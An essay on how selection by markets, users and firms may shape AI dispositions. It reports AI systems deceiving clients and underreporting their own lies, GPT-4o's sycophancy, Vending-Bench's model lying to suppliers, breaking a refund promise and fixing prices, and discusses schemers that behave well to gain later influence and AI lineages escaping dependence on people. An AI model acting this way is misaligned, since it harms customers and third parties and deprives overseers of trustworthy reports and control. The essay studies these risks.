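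We have to measure whether the correlation is positive or negative, because the arithmetic doesn't determine it. Keeping money helped the invented agent K because a supplier held a clearance sale. In a year without one, K's reserve would have earned nothing, and a company that charged its warehouses for idle cash would have ranked R first. The sign of the correlation may therefore differ between jobs and between years.

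Even a correlation of 0.3 doesn't show that acquisitiveness earns anything. It is enough for selection *of* acquisitive models, but not for selection *for* acquisitiveness. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold gave their colleagues a way to separate the two, which is to measure several traits at once and estimate what each contributes while the others stay constant. Suppose that skill at forecasting prices has a correlation of 0.6 with revenue and 0.5 with acquisitiveness. The direct contribution of acquisitiveness is then

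(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0

All of the hoarding's apparent value came from forecasting skill. But this method only works for traits that somebody has measured, so a firm that kept no record of forecasting skill would have concluded that the hoarding itself was valuable.

### Paying for accuracy and charging for words

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced a correlated response in AI agents. Each market had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted an answer. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, they lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for each token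 of output (tokens are the word fragments in which language models write).

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The agents had no access to the payment rule, their results or any memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan for the market. The model that rewrote the prompts had no access to the rule either.

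Repeated rewriting alone might change prompts in some direction. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version without money, in which two randomly chosen agents left each round and the replacements came from random parents. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
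| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens greatly reduced the agents' accuracy, even though this market neither rewarded accuracy nor penalized mistakes. Language models do long sums better when they write out the steps, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral version, at 0.78, so it came from the model and not from the selection. Surviving prompts in the market that charged for tokens included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations".

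At 309 tokens an answer, the average agent in the second market lost 209 units a round and could last about five rounds. By the end, the average loss had fallen to 60 units a round. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founding prompt.

Selection may not explain all of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral version, which had no selection, and that was about half the rise in the market with fines. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance, but rewriting may tend to make prompts more elaborate, and elaborate prompts give better answers. The market with fines still finished significantly more accurate than the neutral version, though not significantly wordier. Rewriting can't explain the collapse in the other market, because if it has any effect, it raises accuracy.

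This is the clearest experiment on the subject because it has a population, inheritance and a control. The prompts were the replicators, since the weights stayed the same throughout. The market is very artificial, though, because a customer who pays for arithmetic and gets the wrong answer nine times out of ten will normally leave. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to last where somebody checks the work, and expect more trouble where nobody does.

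Pilgrim and colleagues didn't measure acquisitiveness, and their experiment gave the agents little chance to show it, because the balances were entries in the experimenters' program that the agents could neither see nor spend. The researchers write that the cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes. That may be true under his very broad definition of selfishness, but an agent that gives short, wrong answers hasn't gained control of anything.

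### Training on what an audience prefers

Other experiments that people cite as evidence of competitive selection work differently. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them.

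In one method, El and Zou trained the model further on the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. They then had GPT-4o look for harmful content in the texts. The second method gave these results for false claims:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Texts with false claims, before | After |
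|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's abstract reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another, so its figures don't show how much harm came with a given gain. Harm rose in nine of ten comparisons when populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour are also counted. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while its posts became more popular.

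A few of the errors look like ordinary embellishment. One pitch described a watch case as made of a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. It isn't clear that such errors persuaded the audience. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40 per cent more likely to misrepresent the product but hardly more successful. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to human participants, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. So the training improved the pitches for real readers, but we can't tell from this test whether the false claims helped.

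The audience here selected messages rather than models. Each model then changed through training, and no model ended up with more copies than another. The procedure reasonably imitates what a firm might do to its own marketing system before using it, but it provides evidence about training and little evidence about selection in a population.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a third process, in which agents revise their own instructions. Six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only the bidders' claims, and a second GPT-4o agent compared those claims with the facts. After a session, the bidder reflected on it and rewrote its instructions once.

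When nobody had told the bidders whether they could deceive the client, their win rates rose from 2–10 per cent before they "evolved" to 20–48 per cent afterwards. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose much less, from 84–94 per cent to 90–98 per cent. But the bidders also lied more often within a session. GPT-5, for example, went from deceiving in 64 per cent of its turns to 78 per cent. The higher win rates may therefore have come partly from better lies and partly from better bids.

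Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone follows it. One revision by one agent can't establish that. Somebody would have to fill a population with deceptive bidders, introduce a few honest ones and see whether they spread. The comparison with honesty is also muddled, because the audit doesn't suggest that the agents steered towards honesty were honest, though they may have tried to be. When Ying and colleagues steered the revision that way, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, against fewer than four in the unguided version.

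In a real auction, the company using the bidding agent would win the contract. The client would be worse off, and the agent would own no more than before.

### GPT-4o's flattery and its return

OpenAI faced similar pressures in a real product with GPT-4o, once the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company prepared an update in spring 2025. Engineers made many versions, narrowed them down by their scores for intelligence and safety, and tested the best few on a portion of users. One version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep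 them talking, but OpenAI released it on 25 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms much of this. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the favourable response from users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

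Users' approval therefore counted twice, first in training and then in the choice of which version to release. Neither measure was revenue, although a company that depends on subscriptions needs people to return. People also seem to have liked the flattery itself, at least at first, so it was not just a by-product of selection for other traits.

OpenAI went back to the March version. Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The flattery stayed in use because it came in the same model as abilities the company wanted.

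In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Users protested, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That could still be about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Users protested again, and some tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's service for developers, but this time the company retired it anyway. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until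 3 April.

Users' affection thus kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, which gives some support to Hendrycks's expectation that systems that are awkward to switch off will last longer. Some of its character lasted longer, because OpenAI used the protesters' feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-4o stayed because its users wanted it back and OpenAI, which received their subscriptions, agreed. The model didn't organise the protest, and it held no money or computing power that helped it stay.

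The harm could still be serious. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporting doesn't establish how many of these crises flattery caused or worsened.

### Muir's hens

OpenAI compared versions by how individual users responded to them. When agents work side by side, a firm also has to decide whether to score them individually or as a group, and selection can favor opposite temperaments depending on that choice.

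Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death. If a breeder selects the individual hens that lay the most eggs, some of them may lay well because they bully their cage-mates out of food and space. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), the poultry geneticist William Muir instead housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to about 9 per cent in the fourth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, largely because more hens survived to lay.

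Muir's control was an unselected line, not the second line bred from the best individual layers that popular accounts often describe. The evidence for the opposite temperament comes from later comparisons with a commercial strain that breeders had selected largely for individual laying. In those comparisons, the commercial hens killed one another far more often when kept together with untrimmed beaks.

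The invented company could let an agent succeed as the bully did by ranking its warehouses separately. Suppose one agent buys up a scarce part before the other warehouses can order it. Its warehouse gains $500, and the others lose $800 in total. The agent rises in the ranking, and the company copies it. If the company instead compared two regions, each using one kind of agent in all its warehouses, the region with the hoarders would earn less, and the company would drop them.

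AI agents should suit this second method even better than hens do, because copies of one agent are more alike than the birds in any family. But Muir's hens became gentler towards their cagemates, and nobody selected them for how they treated hens in other cages. A company that scores all its agents together would discourage them from raiding its own warehouses, but it could still reward them for raiding a competitor's.

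Scoring individuals doesn't always produce bullies, either. Pilgrim and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game of donations for ten generations, with the better-scoring half surviving each generation. Under the same scoring rule, cooperation increased among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and didn't increase reliably with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral control, so some of these changes could have come from how each model wrote new strategies.

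### When higher earnings go with acquisitiveness

Wrong sums, an invented silicone case and flattery are all harmful, but none is an acquisitive disposition, because none involves holding on to resources. People often treat any harmful by-product of competition as evidence of power-seeking, and these cases are not. They do make it plausible that selection for revenue could change acquisitiveness too, but they don't show whether it would increase or decrease.

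A positive correlation is more likely in some jobs than in others, because the agent needs something to save and a later use for it. An arithmetic agent that answers one question and forgets it has neither. K had a monthly budget and a task that lasted all year, so the money it kept in January could pay for stock in September. As firms give agents longer tasks and larger budgets, agents will have more opportunities to benefit from a reserve.

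It also matters whether the firm subtracts the cost of what the agent holds. K's balance grew by 1,000 dollars a month to 8,000 before the sale. If the company could have earned 1 per cent a month on that money elsewhere, the reserve cost it

1% × (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 8,000) = 360 dollars

K was worth copying for its thrift only if the cheap stock saved more than the 360 dollars. A company that judges agents by gross sales, or counts the balance as a success, will never notice that amount and will favour agents that hold too much. Rewarding agents for the growth of whatever they manage has the same effect.

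Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with 500 dollars, and scores it on its final bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about 8,000 dollars on average, a record at the time. The model also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and agreed on prices with competing agents in a version with several businesses.

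This is acquisitive conduct, but the instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, so it didn't gather more than the task required. Nobody copied a model because of its score, so the result isn't evidence about selection. In a real business, the owner would keep the 8,000 dollars and face any lawsuits. Selection would begin if a developer used such scores to decide which checkpoint to keep. It would favour models that are good at making money for whoever gives the order, and perhaps models that are careless about cheating outsiders.

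Selection for revenue works directly against theft from the company, because money that an agent diverts to itself is missing from the revenue on which the company judges it. Money that the agent gains for the company adds to that revenue, so there is a strong reason not to expect acquisition for the agent itself to spread along with acquisition for the company.

But an agent that steals can still rank first if it is skilled enough. If it earns 110 units where its competitors earn 100, and diverts 2, the company receives 108 and keeps the agent. An agent can survive selection for revenue as long as it steals less than its greater skill brings in, at least until an equally skilled but honest version appears. To do better, the company has to find the missing 2 units, so the strength of its audit matters.

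Researchers can't rely on the agent's own account of where the money went. Ying and colleagues asked their bidders to identify their own deceptive statements. Agents that had revised their instructions without guidance, or towards honesty, identified all of them. Among agents encouraged to deceive, Gemini identified only 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent. The experiment was about lies to clients, but similar omissions would matter in a report on spending.

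Finally, a habit of saving is a disposition only if it carries over to tasks in which a reserve is useless. The company can delete K's habit if it is a line in the prompt, but a habit that training has put into the weights may also appear in an agent that answers customers' letters. Deceptive habits have carried over to new scenarios. Ying and colleagues took bidders that had revised their instructions towards deception in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time, while Qwen's honesty-guided version won 67 per cent of the time. Whether hoarding would transfer as easily is unknown.

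### The same record from different motives

An agent's earnings don't show what it would do if it could keep the money. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, address this problem in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They think of an AI system as containing many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces leads developers or the training process to select that pattern. One can then ask which motives would lead to the selected behaviour.

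Several different motivations could usually lead a system to behave in ways that get it selected. Some systems might pursue selection itself, or something close to it, such as a high reward in training. Mallen and Shlegeris call these fitness-seekers. Others, which they call schemers, might behave well in order to be selected because they want something that selection makes possible later, such as influence in the world. Others might have a mixture of drives, with no single aim, that happens to produce high-scoring behaviour.

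Suppose the company tests three versions of K with identical accounts. The first spends and saves to increase the company's profit. The second aims for a good score in the annual review, and the third wants to remain in charge of a large account because it has plans for the money. As long as all three behave the same way, choosing for revenue can't favour one over another. Which one the company gets will depend on which motives training was likely to produce, and on small differences in how well a system with each motive does the job.

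The model gives the schemer no advantage over the loyal agent, and a schemer that spends effort on its plans may do slightly worse. But this also means that a good record is weak evidence of loyalty. The versions behave differently only when their aims call for different actions, for example when the company proposes to halve K's account, or when K could move money without anyone noticing. If the reward favors conduct that the company doesn't want, the loyal version falls behind, because it won't do what the other two will do for the score.

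### The case for submissive systems

Boudry and Friederich expect human selection to make AI systems tamer, as it did with most dogs. On their view, revenue and acquisitiveness should often be negatively correlated. Customers pay for agents that do what they ask, and an agent that fights over its budget takes up its employer's time.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a deeper reason to expect language models not to be acquisitive. Living things have to maintain themselves against constant damage and decay, and natural selection has given them drives that help. A dislike of bitter tastes, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for the selection that would otherwise remove the animal. Language models don't have to feed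 or repair themselves, and they take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

Heylighen's argument describes current language models better than it describes what selection might turn them into. In the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents had to cover their costs or disappear. The instruction "Silence is mandatory" stopped costly behaviour before it led to bankruptcy, roughly as a dislike of bitterness protects an animal from poison. This worked even though the agents had no wish to survive. If agents had to pay for their own computing over long periods, instructions to build up a reserve could spread in the same way. So Heylighen's argument holds best where a principal pays the bills and decides what to keep.

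The GPT-4o update is better evidence for the case. When OpenAI gave more weight to what users liked, the model became more agreeable and eager to please. If choosing for approval naturally tended to produce dominant systems, we would have expected a different result. The episode also shows that a system's submissiveness isn't always good for the person it submits to.

An agent can also be submissive to its owner and ruthless to everyone else. Breeders selected guard dogs both to obey their handlers and to bite strangers. The model in Vending-Bench followed its instructions and harmed customers and suppliers in doing so. Selecting agents for usefulness to the buyer could therefore make them less likely to take from their principals but more likely to take from others on their principals' behalf. In a single score for "acquisitiveness", these two changes could cancel out.

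Experimenters could test these predictions by modifying the market of Pilgrim and colleagues. Each agent would manage a budget over a long task and could return or keep whatever it didn't spend. Some markets would hold occasional sales, others would hold none, and the neutral version would stay as a control. The experimenters would then give the surviving prompts a new task in which a reserve was useless, along with an unwatched account into which the agents could move money. If they kept more money there than agents from the neutral version, selection for revenue would have produced an acquisitive disposition. If they returned the money, selection would have produced agents that save only when a reserve is useful.

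## Ask how long human choice favours AI conduct that benefits people

An experiment like that could show which habits a market favours while its rules stay fixed, but not how long people will keep setting the rules. In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had paid too little attention to people's part in the process. Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, had offered only verbal arguments.

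Cowen wanted a model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AI systems will evolve to please people, at least in the early days. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie what an agent receives to the results it delivers. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them. Cowen said he didn't know where pleasing people would lead over time, and he wondered whether some buyers would choose ruthless agents.

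Researchers have since built several such models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a draft dated 18 November, contains the model closest to Cowen's request. It works out when human choices favour AI conduct that benefits people and when they stop favouring it.

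### How shared failures can favour service to people

Copies of an AI system can all fail at once, because they share weights, data centres and power supplies. A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), shows why this matters with a simple example. In every generation, each copy in a lineage chooses between finishing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

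A copy has the best odds of success, 80 per cent, if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct. Some copies then succeed whichever choice the environment rewards, although the average success rate falls to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

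Lo and Zhao apply this reasoning to AI systems that need people's help to recover from failures. They count AI activity in instances, each a fixed amount of computing power, and measure time in cycles of training and deployment that last about three months to a year. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance uses everything it earns to finance more instances of its lineage. A serving instance spends part of its earnings on work that benefits people, such as public health. In some cycles, a failure strikes the whole lineage. People then restore some of the instances and may prefer those that served them.

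| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a shared failure strikes in a given cycle | 0.1 |
| c | Share of its normal earnings that an instance gives up by serving people | 0.2 |
| s | Chance that people help a serving instance; their chance of helping a self-directed one is 1 − s | 0.9 |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances | 0.8 |
| hH | Instances that people restore, after a failure, for each one they help | 1 |
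| hA | Instances that the lineage restores by itself, for each one it had | 0 at first |
| m | Instances that a self-directed instance finances in a normal cycle | 1.5 |
| B | Extra instances that people finance in a normal cycle for each one they help, as a fraction of m | 0 at first |
| f | Share of a lineage's instances that serve people | varies |
| f* | The value of f at which the lineage grows fastest in the long run | calculated |

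Without ordinary rewards (B = 0), a normal cycle multiplies the lineage by m(1 − fc). A failure multiplies it by (1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of these two numbers:

p log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

Finding the value of f where this stops rising gives

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

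A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The formula applies when s is greater than 0.5.

The term p/c measures the value of service as insurance against failure. It rises when failures are more frequent and falls when service takes more resources. The middle term is subtracted because people sometimes mistakenly restore a self-directed instance, which then benefits without having provided the service. The last term is subtracted to account for the lineage's ability to recover by itself.

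### A worked example

With the values in the table, f* is 0.5 − 0.1125, or about 0.39. The next table shows what happens to 100 instances over ten cycles, nine of them normal and one with a failure.

| Share serving people | Multiplier in a normal cycle | Multiplier in a failure | Instances after ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 384 |
| 0.39 | 1.38 | 0.41 | 763 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 464 |

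The wholly self-directed lineage does worst of the three because a single failure destroys 90 per cent of it, even though a self-directed instance leaves more copies per cycle on average (1.36) than a serving one (1.17). Lineages that happen to mix the two kinds of conduct become more common, and this doesn't require any instance to care about people or foresee the failure.

The advantage shrinks quickly when lineages can restore themselves. If hA is 0.2 of hH, the favoured share falls from 0.39 to 0.16. It reaches zero at a ratio of about 0.34, when a lineage's own capacity is still only a third of what people could provide. Even if people judged every instance correctly, service would last only until the ratio reached about 0.56.

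Selection also favours some service only if people's accuracy, s, is greater than about 0.74, even when a lineage cannot restore itself at all. Tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 0.5.

Ordinary rewards can favour service far more strongly than restoration after failures does. If people also give instances extra resources in normal cycles, a serving instance receives rB more than a self-directed one. When rB is at least c, which here requires B to be at least 0.25, this makes up for everything it loses by serving. Serving instances then do at least as well as self-directed ones in every kind of cycle, so selection favours full service however rare failures are and however well the lineage can restore itself. In this example the insurance value also helps, so the favoured share already reaches 1 when B is about 0.14.

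The intermediate result of 0.39 assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao also consider the case where all instances act alike in each cycle. Mixing then no longer protects the lineage, and selection favours either full service or none. With the numbers above, it favours full service if the lineage cannot restore itself, but none once hA exceeds about 2.4 per cent of hH. Copies that run on the same weights and instructions often behave alike, so this case deserves more attention.

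### Why dependence on people is not enough

An AI system can depend on people without having an incentive to benefit them. People often miss this distinction when they argue that AI will probably treat us kindly because it needs human engineers, electricity and money. Lo and Zhao begin with an 1863 version of the argument by the novelist Samuel Butler, who reasoned that machines would probably treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours.

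In the example, when s = 0.7, without human help a lineage that cannot restore itself would die out in the first failure. It still grows fastest if none of its instances serve people, because people mistakenly restore enough of the self-directed ones.

Benefits that reach every lineage equally provide no incentive either. Suppose one lineage runs clinics and a competitor does nothing for anyone. The clinics make people healthier and richer, so after the next failure people can restore twice as many instances as before. If they restore both lineages without distinction, the competitor gains as much as the lineage that ran the clinics. But the clinics cost that lineage a fifth of its earnings in every normal cycle. If the two started equal, after ten such cycles it will be about 11 per cent of its competitor's size. Service can survive competition only if the lineage that provides it gets a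 return that the others don't.

A lineage's dependence on people can also decrease over time. Lo and Zhao consider a lineage that can spend part of its earnings on restoring itself, for example by paying for backups. In the example, 1 unit of earnings spent on service brings 4 extra units of human restoration (r·hH/c = 0.8/0.2). If spending the same amount on backups restores more than 4 units, selection abruptly switches from service to backups. The lineage still sets aside about 8 per cent of its earnings as insurance, but people no longer benefit from it.

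Growth in the AI population alone can have the same effect if people can restore only a limited number of instances in total. For the lineage whose own capacity is 0.2 of the human capacity per instance, doubling the AI population halves each instance's share of human help and raises the ratio to 0.4. This is above the limit of 0.34, so the favoured share of service falls from 0.16 to zero, although neither the technology nor people's judgement has changed.

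### Why people may stop choosing carefully

Someone has to find out which systems served people, and this takes time and money. Lo and Zhao call this work targeting. Careful targeting can be a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed.

For example, the invented purchasing company might spend 1,000 dollars a year checking how its agents behave. If the check prevents 5,000 dollars of harm, spread evenly over 100 firms including the company, the firms together gain 4,000 dollars after the cost of the check, but the company gets back only 50 of the 1,000 dollars it spent. If it could keep 30 per cent of the benefit and share the rest evenly among all 100 firms, it would receive 1,535 dollars, which is more than the check costs.

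Lo and Zhao model this with two types of people, one that gives something up to choose carefully which AI systems to help and one that helps AI systems at random. If everyone enjoys the benefits equally, the careful type always does worse and eventually disappears. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, they may survive, but only when there are enough of them to change how AI lineages evolve.

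In the example, careful people choose correctly 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 50 per cent. Overall accuracy reaches the required 0.74 only if at least about 59 per cent of people are careful. The favoured share of service is 0.25 if 80 per cent are careful and 0.39 if everyone is. Below 59 per cent, a careful person makes the extra effort but gets no better conduct in return.

The careful and careless types pass on their habits by inheritance, which is an odd way to describe how people learn to check software. People can also stop checking because they see others save money that way. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of imitation. In its game, users decide whether to adopt a developer's systems and how often to check them, while developers decide whether to make the systems safe. Both sides copy strategies that have high payoffs.

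In one set of simulations, a safe system added 4 units to its user's payoff and an unsafe one subtracted 0.8. Making a system safe reduced the developer's payoff by 0.5, while the penalty for an unsafe system was only 0.1, so the law did little to deter developers. When checking a system reduced the user's payoff only slightly, users who checked became common and developers made their systems safe. When each check subtracted 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, because users checked less once systems were safe and developers then went back to unsafe ones. When each check subtracted 1, users at first adopted systems without checking, developers switched to unsafe ones, and most users then stopped using AI.

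This supports Lo and Zhao's warning about neglected targeting without relying on their assumption about inheritance. It also suggests cheaper checks as a remedy, since they can be enough to keep developers acting safely. In the same model, a penalty larger than the cost of safety can have that effect even when users have stopped checking. But Bashir and colleagues apply the penalty whenever somebody adopts an unsafe system, which assumes that a regulator notices and so moves the checking from users to the regulator.

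### Whether the favoured amount is enough

Lineages may serve people at the rate that suits their own growth while people need more. Lo and Zhao treat a serving instance as adding to human population growth and a self-directed one as reducing it. If g is the good done by one serving instance, d is the damage done by one self-directed instance, and AI's influence can grow without limit, people need the share of service to be at least

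d / (g + d)

When the good and the damage are equal, the required share is 0.5, so the favoured share of 0.39 is too low. When a serving instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does damage, the required share drops to a third, and 0.39 is enough. But this holds only while lineages depend almost completely on people, because the favoured share drops below a third if their own restoration capacity exceeds about 5 per cent of the human capacity. Selection can therefore keep favouring some service long after the amount has become too small to meet the requirement.

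Lo and Zhao prove that the human population declines towards zero, the worst outcome, when the AI population can outgrow it without any human restoration. If lineages cannot restore themselves, human numbers cannot shrink to zero in the model. As people decline, they restore fewer AI instances, so the AI population collapses at the next failures and its harmful influence fades. Butler's dependence therefore protects people from extinction in the model, but it does not prevent a steep decline first.

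Much of this argument depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that self-directed activity does "damage" to people. They do not derive the harm from an account of what the instances do. An AI system that designs bridges for paying customers, and whose earnings all go into running more copies, would count as self-directed even though people use the bridges.

### How long good conduct lasts after control ends

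For now, people also influence how AI evolves more directly, by choosing which systems to deploy and copy, much as breeders do with domesticated animals. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty on the replication of systems that people judge to be self-directed. A strong enough penalty can favour systems that serve people, even without shared failures. But Harris, like Lo and Zhao, shows that imperfect evaluation can reward systems for appearing to behave well.

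Once people lose this control, the outcome depends on which lineages they still choose to help. If they help at random and service takes 5 per cent of earnings, the size of a fully serving lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value over 50 normal cycles, or roughly one human generation.

If people still target their help, the change can be much slower. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which control had left most instances serving people, but selection would eventually reduce the share that did so to 0.48, 0.20 or 0.38. In all three, the share still averaged at least 0.87 over the first 50 cycles, or one human generation. It typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to approach its final value, which is 300 to 1,100 years if a cycle lasts six months.

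Because of these delays, good behaviour by AI systems decades after people lost control would be weak evidence that anything still favoured it. The delays also weaken the bleaker results, because Lo and Zhao mostly assume that AI conduct adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. Laws, companies and technology would change many times in 300 years.

### What nobody has measured

The values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in the worked example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Estimating p would require a record of failures that wiped out every instance of a lineage, where nobody then restored the lineage. Lo and Zhao know of no such record. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

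To test how much the result depends on the model's inputs, they drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered reasonable, with lineages that could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough service to meet people's needs in 2.4 per cent of the draws. Adding ordinary rewards with B = 0.2 raised this to 36.4 per cent. When they instead changed four of the ranges together, making failures more frequent, judgement more accurate, service less burdensome and the required share lower, the figure was 99.7 per cent. The model can be used to justify almost any degree of optimism until somebody measures its inputs, and none of these percentages is the probability of a good future.

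The restoration mechanism also needs evidence. When a data centre recovers from a power cut, its operator normally restarts everything that customers are paying for, whatever each program did for humanity. That would put s close to 0.5, where selection favours no service at all. OpenAI did restore a particular model, GPT-4o, but because users missed it. Ordinary payments for useful work are much more common than rescues after a disaster, so B is probably the better place to look for an incentive.

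### What changes when owners decide on reinvestment

Lo and Zhao's model has no firms. They acknowledge that real selection may also act through the organisations that develop and deploy AI, but leave this for later work. In their model, the resources an instance earns go towards creating more instances of its own lineage, whereas in commerce the principal decides how to use the earnings.

An owner who treats all instances alike, by reinvesting the same fraction of what each one earns, does not change the favoured share. If she reinvests 75 per cent, m becomes 0.75m and the lineage grows more slowly. But m does not appear in the formula for f*, so the favoured share remains 0.39.

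Slower growth can still matter a great deal. In the example with hA = 0.2, a wholly self-directed lineage that reinvests everything can keep growing without human help, with an average growth rate of

0.1 × ln 0.2 + 0.9 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.20

If the owner reinvests less than about 80 per cent, this rate becomes negative. The AI population can then no longer keep outgrowing people's capacity to restore it, and the proof that people eventually decline no longer applies. Owners who spend their profits could prevent the worst outcome without intending to, although Dutta and Radner's result suggests that firms that pay out less may last longer.

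The owner has more influence if she reinvests at different rates for serving and self-directed instances. A serving instance earns 80 per cent as much as a self-directed one, but if she reinvests at a rate 25 per cent higher for serving instances, they leave just as many copies (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Selection then favours service fully, because serving doesn't reduce the number of copies in the lineage. If she instead reinvests at half the rate for serving instances, they leave 40 per cent as many copies. Serving then reduces copies by 60 per cent, compared with 20 per cent at equal rates, and the favoured share falls to about 0.05.

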